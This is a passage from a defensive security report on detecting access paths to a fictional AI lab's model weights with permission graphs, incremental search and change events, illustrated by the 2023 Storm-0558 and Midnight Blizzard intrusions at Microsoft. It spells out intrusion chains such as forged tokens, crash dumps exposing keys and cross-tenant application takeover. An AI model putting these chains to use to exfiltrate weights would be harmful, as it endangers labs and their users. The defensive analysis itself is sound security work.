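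A safer program reads the current setting whenever it receives an event. It should also store the event, because a grant that lasted two minutes will be gone by the time the program reads the setting.

| Method | Delay | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled snapshot | Up to the interval between snapshots, plus collection time | Repeated reading of every system | Access that starts and ends between snapshots |
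| Change events | About five minutes on average for CloudTrail, and the polling interval for Entra queries | Charges for records and storage, and a program to turn events into edges | Regions, projects and systems without a feed |
| Check before deployment | None, because it runs before the change | Charges for some checks, and engineers' waiting time | Changes made outside the code |

A lab protecting model weights needs all three. The daily export is still useful alongside the events, because any difference between it and the updated graph points to an event that the program missed or processed incorrectly.

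### Checking a change before it takes effect

Many companies write their cloud configuration as code, and a deployment tool creates the roles and policies that the code describes. Checking that code can stop an attack path before anyone can use it.

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer offers such checks, announced in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (AWS, 2023). One compares a new policy with an existing one. According to AWS, it returns "PASS" if the new policy allows nothing extra and "FAIL" if it does. Other checks look for particular permissions, and AWS later added checks for public access and access to critical resources (AWS, 2024). Like Zelkova, the checks use automated reasoning. AWS charges for each check for new access (AWS, *Checks for validating policies*).

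An example workflow from AWS runs whenever someone proposes a change to the main branch of a policy repository. It first compares the proposed policy with a reference policy, then looks for critical permissions. In AWS's example, a policy fails if it lets its holder stop or delete CloudTrail logging. The fictional lab's list of critical permissions would also include reading the weight bucket, decrypting with its key and changing the bucket's or key's policy.

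AWS suggests automatically approving policies that pass the checks and having people inspect the rest. This is too lenient for a lab with valuable weights, because each check covers only one policy and an attack path can run through several that each look harmless. For example, a policy that lets ten people edit the scheduler's settings doesn't mention the bucket or the key, but it could let them switch off the signature check on training jobs.

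To catch this, the lab can apply the proposed change to a copy of the graph, run the backward search, and reject the change if it would let anyone new reach the weights. Both kinds of check should use the policy that the deployment tool will create, because this can differ from the source code, as it did in the British government case.

Neither check covers changes that an administrator makes directly in the cloud console. The lab can limit direct changes to emergencies, but it still needs change events to detect those changes.

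### Updating the search without starting again

The simplest method is to run a full backward search after every change. An incremental search saves work by storing the next node on one working path for each principal that can reach the weights.

When someone adds an edge A → B, the program does the following:

1. If B cannot reach the weights, or A already can, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it marks A as able to reach the weights and records B as A's next node.
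3. It searches backwards from A, marking only principals that could not reach the weights before.

When someone removes an edge A → B, the program has more to do:

1. If A's recorded path does not use that edge, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it removes the marks from A and from every principal whose recorded path runs through A.
3. For each of them, it follows the remaining edges until it finds a principal that is still marked.
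4. If it finds one, it restores the marks along that route. If not, the principal has lost access.

The second step is necessary because of cycles. Suppose A and B can take over each other's accounts, and only A has an edge to the weights. If the lab removes that edge, neither can reach the weights, but the edges between A and B remain. A program that left both marks in place would wrongly show each as able to reach the weights through the other.

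In the fictional lab's original configuration, a researcher had paths through both the release pipeline and a training job. If the recorded path used the pipeline, removing the researcher's push rights would trigger a search that would find the route through Train, so the researcher would stay in the count.

The known limits depend on which changes the program has to handle.

| Changes to the graph | Time needed |
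|---|---|
| Additions only | Proportional to V + E for all additions together |
| Removals only | At most about E × (log V)⁴ for all removals together, on average |
| Both | In the worst case, probably not much better than a new search after each change |

Bernstein, Probst and Wulff-Nilsen (2019) proved the second result with a randomized algorithm in *Decremental Strongly-Connected Components and Single-Source Reachability in Near-Linear Time*. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Decremental Graphs* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses no randomness and whose total time grows only slightly faster than E. The limit in the last row is conditional, in that a much faster method would also lead to faster solutions for other problems that computer scientists have long failed to speed up.

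At a real company's scale, these guarantees help less than they seem to. SpecterOps ran AWSHound on a graph of 160,000 nodes, for which (log₂ V)⁴ is about 90,000. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee for removals beats repeated full searches on that graph only after about 90,000 removals.

Hanauer, Henzinger and Schulz (2019) tested simpler algorithms in *Fully Dynamic Single-Source Reachability in Practice*, leaving out the most sophisticated ones because they expected those to be slow. Their real data included the changing links between Wikipedia articles in six languages, with up to 2.2 million nodes. A method much like the one above was the fastest on these networks. Removals took more than 89% of the updating time, even though at most 13% of removals in the Wikipedia networks affected a recorded path.

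A few removals can be extremely slow. On one random graph, a single removal took about ten minutes, while none took more than 150 milliseconds on the other 19 graphs of that density. The researchers avoided such cases by starting over whenever a removal affected more than a quarter of the nodes.

For a lab, new edges are the urgent updates and also take less compute than removals, so the program can process them immediately. It can handle removals in batches, because a late removal only leaves a false path in the graph for a while. However, it has to classify each change by its effect on the graph, because deleting a deny statement can add edges and adding one can remove them.

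Deriving the edges usually takes longer than searching them, so the lab saves more time by re-deriving only the edges that a change could affect than by speeding up the search. An edit to a bucket policy affects access to one bucket, but an edit to a service control policy can affect every principal in an account.

### Paths that no snapshot contains

Even frequent snapshots can miss an attacker who waits. Ngo, Guo and Nguyen (2024), in *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys*, define an attack path whose edges the attacker uses at increasing times:

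t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ

An attacker can take over one computer, wait there until an administrator signs in, and then continue. In one example with ten time steps, snapshots at seven of the steps miss this path.

Sometimes no single snapshot of the graph shows the whole attack path. Suppose identity A can take over identity B only on Monday, and B can read the weights only on Tuesday. An attacker who controls A can steal B's credentials on Monday and use them on Tuesday. Merging both days' edges into one graph would reveal this path, but it would also show a false path if the days were reversed.

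A defender can keep the order by dividing the history into periods in which nothing changed. The program runs the backward search on the latest period, then on each earlier one in turn, keeping every mark it has made. In the example, Tuesday's search marks B and Monday's search marks A. If the dates were reversed, A would stay unmarked. The method assumes that an attacker keeps control of an account after the edge that led to it disappears, so the history should go back as far as stolen credentials can last, which is 90 days for some refresh tokens.

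In *Catch Me if You Can*, Ngo, Guo and Nguyen (2023) measured how much such edges change. They analysed 102 days of sign-ins at an unnamed organisation with 270 users and 338 computers. The 14,249 sessions involved only 1,015 different user-computer pairs, so most sign-ins repeated an earlier pair, but new pairs appeared throughout the period.

The researchers also tested where to place decoys that would block an attacker's paths. They ran a simulation where each session had an even chance of being active. When they planned the decoys from a single snapshot, an attacker who could recognise them still had a path to the domain administrator from 97% of the starting points. Plans based on 50 or more snapshots reduced this to 89%, the lowest possible share with that number of decoys.

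The researchers then added the real sign-in times to a synthetic network and planned the decoys using about the first ten days of data. The decoys held the attacker's average success rate below 6%, but did noticeably worse during a burst of new connections in the sixth week. They recommend renewing the plan periodically. A lab's list of choke points also needs periodic updates, since new edges can create paths that bypass them.

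### From a change to an alert

The fictional lab combines these methods in a loop:

1. Collect change events continuously and a full export every day.
2. Re-derive the edges that each change affects.
3. Update the lists of people and machines that can reach the weights, and of pairs of people who can do so together.
4. Compare the lists, name by name, with the last approved version.
5. Alert the security team to every addition, and show the path and the change that opened it.
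6. Block or reverse the change where possible.

The lab has to compare the lists of pairs as well as the totals, because the total stays the same if one person loses access on the day another gains it. Legitimate changes also alter the lists. Hiring one engineer with push rights, for example, raises the number of pairs from 699 to 705, since the newcomer could work with any of the six administrators. The lab requires two people to approve each new list, because anyone who could approve it alone could hide a path that way.

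Suppose a release fails, an engineer proposes letting Release accept jobs from any branch for an hour, and a hurried reviewer approves the change. All 120 engineers who can push code have a path to the weights again, and a daily snapshot has a 4% chance of showing it. With change events, the alert arrives after about five minutes. A thief who was ready would need another 14 minutes to finish downloading the working copy, so someone has to respond within that time. Testing the change on a copy of the graph would have stopped it before deployment.

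Reversing changes automatically would be faster, but a program that can rewrite the weight bucket's policy would belong in the target set. A safer program can only attach a prepared policy that denies access to the weights. It may occasionally interrupt a training run by mistake, so the lab has to decide in advance which alerts justify that risk.

### When the count falls for the wrong reason

If a broken collector skips an account, the attack paths through that account disappear from the graph, which can look like a security improvement. A sudden drop in the number of paths should therefore trigger an alert unless a known change explains it.

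The lab can compare the accounts in each export with the organisation's full list of accounts. It can also compare the number of roles, groups and keys with the previous day's. If an account is missing, the graph builder should keep its last good data, label the data with its age and stop reporting the count as current.

A silent event feed is just as misleading. If CloudTrail cannot reach its log bucket, it retries delivery for 30 days, and the lab sees no changes in the meantime. The lab can check that events still arrive by scheduling a small change, such as editing the tag on an empty bucket every hour. An attacker might also switch off logging, so that action needs its own alert through a separate channel.

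The most direct test is to plant a permission and see whether the graph shows it. The lab creates a test account and gives it a path to an empty bucket that the graph treats as a target. The lab should never plant a path to the real weights. Separate tests should cover group membership, role trust, key policies, pipeline rules and eligible roles. Some grants should last only a few minutes. In each test, the lab checks whether the path appears, whether the alert reaches a person in time and whether the path disappears after the permission is removed.

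A perfect score on a few tests is weak evidence. If the system finds all n planted paths, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 14% for 20 tests and 5% for 60. The calculation assumes that the planted paths resemble real ones, but testers can plant only the kinds of path they have thought of.

### Protecting the graph and its collectors

A complete graph would save a thief weeks of exploration, and the collectors that supply its data need broad access. AWS Config's role, for example, has read permissions for more than 100 services, according to AWS.

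A collector needs to read settings but not stored files. General "read-only" policies often allow both, so the lab should write a narrower policy and explicitly deny the collector access to the weights and their keys. The collector also belongs in the graph as a principal, with incoming edges from everyone who administers its server or can change its code.

Collecting session data in Active Directory can require administrator rights on the computers being queried. A single collector with those rights everywhere would create an attack path from ordinary workstations to the most powerful servers. SpecterOps recommends separate collectors for different tiers, with a dedicated server and service account for Tier Zero. An intruder who takes over the workstation collector then gains no rights over Tier Zero systems.

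The collectors should send their exports to the graph store so that the store needs no credentials for the lab's accounts. Only a few people should be able to search the whole graph, and the lab should log their searches. Most teams need only the findings about their own systems. Old exports and backups need the same protection, since many of the paths in them may still work.

Permission to change the graph is as sensitive as permission to read it. Someone who can delete an edge, edit the target set or stop a collector can hide a path without changing anything in the cloud. The lab should keep the collectors' original exports where the graph's administrators cannot alter them, and regularly use a second system to rebuild the graph from those exports and compare it with the live one. If an outside vendor hosts the graph, the vendor needs its own node among the providers, because its staff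 may be able to see every path to the weights.

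## Testing the graph against two intrusions at Microsoft

In 2023, two state-backed spy groups broke into Microsoft's systems to read email. One used a stolen signing key, and nobody has established how it got the key. The other followed a chain of permissions that began at a forgotten test account. Neither group is known to have looked for model weights, but both intrusions are documented well enough to check what a permission graph would have contained beforehand, who could have built it, and from what data.

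### A consumer key that opened enterprise mail

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The fullest description of the intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts. The review links Storm-0558 to the Chinese government and reports that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

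Storm-0558 had a copy of a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so it could forge tokens for any user it chose. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. They had no alerts for the age of active keys.

A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a shared service listing the active keys of its consumer and enterprise systems, but the software libraries that checked tokens didn't tell the two kinds of key apart. Neowin's *Microsoft explains how a Chinese hacker group was able to access government* quotes Microsoft as saying that the mail system's developers wrongly assumed the libraries did the complete check. Without that check, the key gave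 access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months later it had confirmed none of them. It suspects the theft is connected to a 2021 intrusion, in which Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails) that the engineer's account could access. It soon realised that it had no dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

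### What a graph could have held

The table sorts the steps by who could have seen them in a permission graph before the mail theft. The first two steps come from the 2021 intrusion, so their place in the chain is conjecture.

| Step | What made it possible | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Spies compromise an engineer's device before Microsoft buys the company | A security failure at the smaller company | Not a permission |
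| Spies copy the engineer's sign-in token and enter Microsoft's network | Microsoft's decision to give the engineer corporate credentials on that device | Microsoft only |
| Spies obtain the signing key | Unknown | Microsoft only, if the route used permissions |
| The key still works in 2023 | Microsoft had stopped replacing keys | Not a permission, though Microsoft could have recorded the key's age |
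| Spies forge tokens for consumer accounts | The key's normal authority | Microsoft only |
| Enterprise mail accepts the forged tokens | A missing check in software | Not a permission |
| Spies read the mail | Each user's right to read their own mailbox | The customer |

A customer's graph would have contained only the last step, along with the general fact that its mail system trusted Microsoft's sign-in service.

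Microsoft could have built a more useful graph by including the signing key as a node. Edges would lead from the key to every consumer account. Other edges would lead to the key from everyone who could read it or administer the system that held it. If the node had also recorded the key's creation and retirement dates, a daily search for keys past retirement would have flagged this one from March 2021, more than two years before the spies are known to have used it.

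The edges into the key are harder to draw. Microsoft's leading hypothesis would look like this:

engineer's account → debugging environment → crash dump → signing key

No policy grants the third edge, which exists only if the dump contains the key. To find it, a graph builder would need to know what the program keeps in memory and where its dumps go. Microsoft has said its procedures once allowed staff to move dumps out of the secure signing environment. That would justify marking the edge as possible, which would have been enough to prompt someone to check what the dumps contained.

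The edge from the consumer key to enterprise mail can't be derived from permissions. Microsoft ran the two systems separately and meant each to reject the other's keys, so a builder who worked from the design would have left this edge out fairly confidently. A builder can find it by signing a token with a consumer key, presenting it to a test mailbox in the enterprise system, and checking whether the system refuses it. Somebody has to think of this test, but a graph can then store the result and show how far the key reaches.

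The intrusion was visible in a customer's logs, though not in its permissions. The State Department paid for a premium licence that included a log of each time a program opened a mailbox item. Its analysts had written rules that compared this activity with each program's normal behaviour, and one rule raised alerts on 16 June. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that few, if any, other victims had bought these logs. When Microsoft switched them on for the Commerce Department after the theft, it had no earlier records to hand over.

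### From a test account to Microsoft's own mailboxes

The second intrusion was the work of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intrusion began in late November 2023, according to The Stack. Microsoft detected it about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024.

In guidance published that month, Microsoft described how the group tried a few likely passwords against a small number of accounts. The group routed the attempts through home internet connections to make them look ordinary. One password worked on an account without multifactor authentication in an old test tenant. From there the group took control of an old test application that had "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment". It used that application to give its own new applications the right to read mailboxes.

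Microsoft didn't say what the elevated access was or how a test application came to have it. Andy Robbins, one of BloodHound's creators, filled in the gaps. The reconstruction in Robbins (2024), in *Microsoft Breach*, depends on how Entra ID handles an application that works in more than one tenant. The application's registration stays in its home tenant, and each other tenant that uses it has a local account for it, called a service principal. A credential added to the registration also works for the service principals elsewhere. Whoever controls the registration in a test tenant therefore controls the application's account in the corporate tenant:

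test account → application's registration → its service principal in the corporate tenant → mailboxes

In the next table, "customer" means the owner of the tenants. Here that was Microsoft, which was in the same position as any other company that uses Entra ID.

| Step | What Microsoft stated | What Robbins inferred | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a test account's password | The account had no multifactor authentication | Nothing further | The customer, for the missing second factor; a weak password is not a permission |
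| Take over the test application | The group compromised it | The group added a credential, using an administrative role or ownership of the application | The customer, from the test tenant's export |
| Enter the corporate tenant | The application had elevated access there | It had a service principal there, probably with the right to grant any application role | The customer, from the corporate tenant's export |
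| Create new applications and a user to approve them | The group created both | Their purpose was to keep access if Microsoft found the first application | The customer, for the right to do so; the new accounts only after another export |
| Let the new applications read mailboxes | The test application granted them the role | This takes rights equal to a Global Administrator's | The customer |
| Read the mail | The group targeted corporate accounts | It could have read every employee's mail | The customer, after another export |

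None of the steps required knowledge that only a cloud provider has. But Microsoft's customers could not have seen this path, because they can't export data from Microsoft's own tenants.

Some of Robbins's inferences are stronger than others. Only five roles let an application grant the mailbox role in this way, and each amounts to full control of the tenant, so the conclusion that the application had full control follows almost directly from Microsoft's statement. He chose AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All from the five because he judged it the most likely. The Stack reports that he admits his analysis is speculative. Microsoft has not published the application's actual role.

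### How BloodHound displays the path

In *Microsoft Breach*, a companion post SpecterOps published on the same day, Hinck (2024) explains that BloodHound records two identifiers for each service principal, one for the tenant it is in and one for the organisation that owns the application. If the two differ, the application is foreign, and people outside the tenant control it. In Microsoft's case, the graph would have shown a foreign service principal with an edge to the corporate tenant itself.

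The paid version of BloodHound raises a finding when a principal outside Tier Zero can grant Tier Zero roles, but in the free version a defender has to run a query to find this. Both versions need a full AzureHound export. Hinck recommends removing complete control from every foreign principal, because the defender doesn't govern that principal's home tenant.

An export from the corporate tenant alone would have stopped at the foreign application. It would have shown that someone outside the tenant had full control, but not that an attacker could gain that control by guessing the password of a test account. Tracing the rest of the path required an export from the test tenant, including who owned the application, who held administrative roles and which accounts lacked a second factor. As in Storm-0501's attack, the missing second factor made an ordinary edge easy for the attacker to traverse.

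Without a graph tool, the path was visible but hard to find. In Robbins's manual check, the Azure portal lists the applications that hold powerful roles but doesn't show each role's name or which tenant owns each application. An administrator has to look up both in the raw data behind the page for every application.

### One path among thousands

A defender can easily trace an attack path through a graph after an intruder has used it, but before the intrusion that path may be one of thousands, too many for any team to fix at once. Robbins and Hinck wrote eight days after Microsoft published its guidance, so they knew what to look for. Their employer also sells a product that finds such paths.

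Microsoft's size makes the objection more serious. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had removed 6.3 million tenants by April 2025. *Securing our future* (2026) reports that it had also removed 1.4 million unused applications by July 2026. Microsoft has not said how many of those applications held dangerous rights. If one in 10,000 did, a small team could have reviewed all 140 in a few weeks. If one in 100 did, there would have been 14,000 to review, and the test application might have gone unreviewed for years.

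Three features would have moved the path up the list without any knowledge of the attacker's plans: the application was one step from full control of the company's directory, it belonged to another tenant, and it could be reached from an account without a second factor. But these features don't prove that something is wrong. Robbins notes that the sign-in company Okta and the software company Quest have applications that legitimately hold such rights in their customers' tenants.

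A fair test would rank the paths in Microsoft's November 2023 configuration by the rules that tools used at the time, and check how far down the list this one appeared. Nobody has published such a test. So far, the evidence supports the claim that a graph could have contained the path, but only weakly supports the claim that Microsoft would have fixed it in time.

In the Storm-0558 intrusion, Microsoft assigned teams to all 46 hypotheses and still could not say how the key got out, so nobody can claim that a graph would have singled out the right route in advance. The key's age could have been flagged without hindsight, because Microsoft had already set a retirement date and missed it. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable partly because other cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. That standard existed before the theft, so it doesn't depend on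 hindsight.

The State Department's analysts faced a similar sorting problem. Their rule had raised false alarms before, the activity could have been normal, and they rated the alert as moderate. They investigated anyway, but a security team can do that for only a handful of alerts or paths.

Microsoft now uses a system of AI agents to look for chains of weaknesses in its cloud services. The system examines source code, identity settings, network layout and the running service together, so it could in principle detect a missing token check that a permission graph can't represent. Microsoft says its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings. That figure means few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many paths the system misses.

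### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes the effort as equivalent to 35,000 engineers working full time. The company tracks its progress against a list of objectives, which numbered 28 in April 2025. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress.

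The table pairs the changes with the weak points in the two intrusions. The figures come from these reports and from a Microsoft progress page that breaks down the November 2025 results by objective.

| Weak point | Change | Latest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Old signing key | Keys kept in hardware modules and replaced automatically | Announced for consumer and enterprise keys in September 2024 |
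| Signing systems that might leak a key | Signing moved to confidential virtual machines | Consumer service moved by April 2025; about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines by November 2025 |
| Inconsistent token checks | One standard library for Microsoft's own applications | More than 94% of Entra ID tokens in November 2025 |
| Account without a second factor | Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication | 99.97% of user and device pairs in July 2026, up from 99.6% in November 2025 |
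| Forgotten applications | Removal of unused ones | 1.4 million by July 2026 |
| Applications with excessive rights | Programme to reduce them | 78% complete in November 2025 |
| Credentials that work across tenants and other boundaries | Isolation of credentials | 98.7% in July 2026, up from about 94% in April 2025 |

These changes address the right weaknesses. Automatic replacement would have made the 2016 key useless long before 2023, and isolating credentials between tenants removes the kind of edge that Midnight Blizzard used. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who sat on that board, also credits Microsoft with "significant effort" to clear out old technology and improve basic security.

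But the figures are Microsoft's own, and even a high percentage can leave the one exception an intruder needs. At 99.97%, three in every 10,000 pairs of users and devices still lack strong authentication. The measure also excludes applications, which sign in without a second factor, and the decisive principal in the Midnight Blizzard case was an application. The 78% figure is more relevant to applications, and more work remains there. Token checks have also failed again since the reforms began, in the actor-token flaw that Microsoft fixed in July 2025.

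Logging has improved less clearly. The review board advised cloud providers to log all access to signing keys and to keep the records for as long as a key is in use plus at least two years. Microsoft's standard is to keep security logs for at least two years. If Storm-0558 took the key during the 2021 intrusion, which lasted from April to August, some of the records would have been deleted under a two-year limit before the discovery in June 2023. Now that Microsoft replaces keys automatically, the gap between the two rules is small, because with monthly replacement the board's rule would require about two years and one month.

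### Signing keys, crash dumps and stored weights

A signing key at a lab's identity provider belongs behind that provider's node in the lab's graph. The review board found that Storm-0558's key could also have given access to other applications that relied on Microsoft's sign-in service, but did not say whether cloud storage was among them.

Some of the board's remedies would not fully protect a lab that uses two clouds. One is for the provider to record every token it issues and reject any token missing from the record, so that a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. Google already does this where it can. The board notes that the check does not work for outside services that rely on a provider's sign-in system. The fictional lab's administrators sign in to AWS this way, through Entra ID, and AWS can't look up tokens in Microsoft's records.

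The lab has signing keys of its own, including the one used to approve code for training jobs. Each key should be a node in the graph, with an owner, a retirement date and a list of the systems meant to accept it. The lab should also test that every other system rejects it. Five keys and eight systems make only 40 combinations, so a program can test them all every night.

Crash dumps matter even more for weights than for keys. A full dump from an inference server running the 70-billion-parameter model could contain the 140-gigabyte working copy. If the server sends its dumps to a debugging system, everyone who can read that system has a path to the weights, even if the bucket policy denies them access. The lab can switch off full dumps on these servers or store them as securely as the weights, and it should add any place that receives dumps to the target set.

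A lab can also apply the State Department's method to storage by listing the programs that normally read its checkpoints and raising an alert when any other program does, even if the request carries a valid token. The lab has to respond much faster than the State Department, which noticed the intrusion about a month after it began, because the working copy takes only about 19 minutes to download.

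Midnight Blizzard's path could exist at a lab whose count is zero. Suppose the fictional lab has an old test tenant that nobody added to the graph. Eight developers can add a credential to a test application there, and the application can grant itself any right in the main tenant. Each of them could use it to put an account into the group that may assume Release, without an administrator's approval:

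developer → test application → its service principal in the main tenant → Entra group → Release → weights

An export from the main tenant would show a foreign application with dangerous rights, but the count of people with a path would stay at zero. Adding the test tenant's export would raise it to eight. Removing the application's service principal from the main tenant would cut all eight paths. If a foreign application belongs to a supplier, the lab can't export the supplier's tenant, so the graph needs an assumed node for that supplier.

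Mailboxes belong in the graph too. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* (2024) reports that Midnight Blizzard tried credentials it found in the stolen mail, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft. An application that can read all of a lab's mail therefore has a possible edge to every account whose password or key someone has emailed. Finding and replacing the credentials removes those edges.
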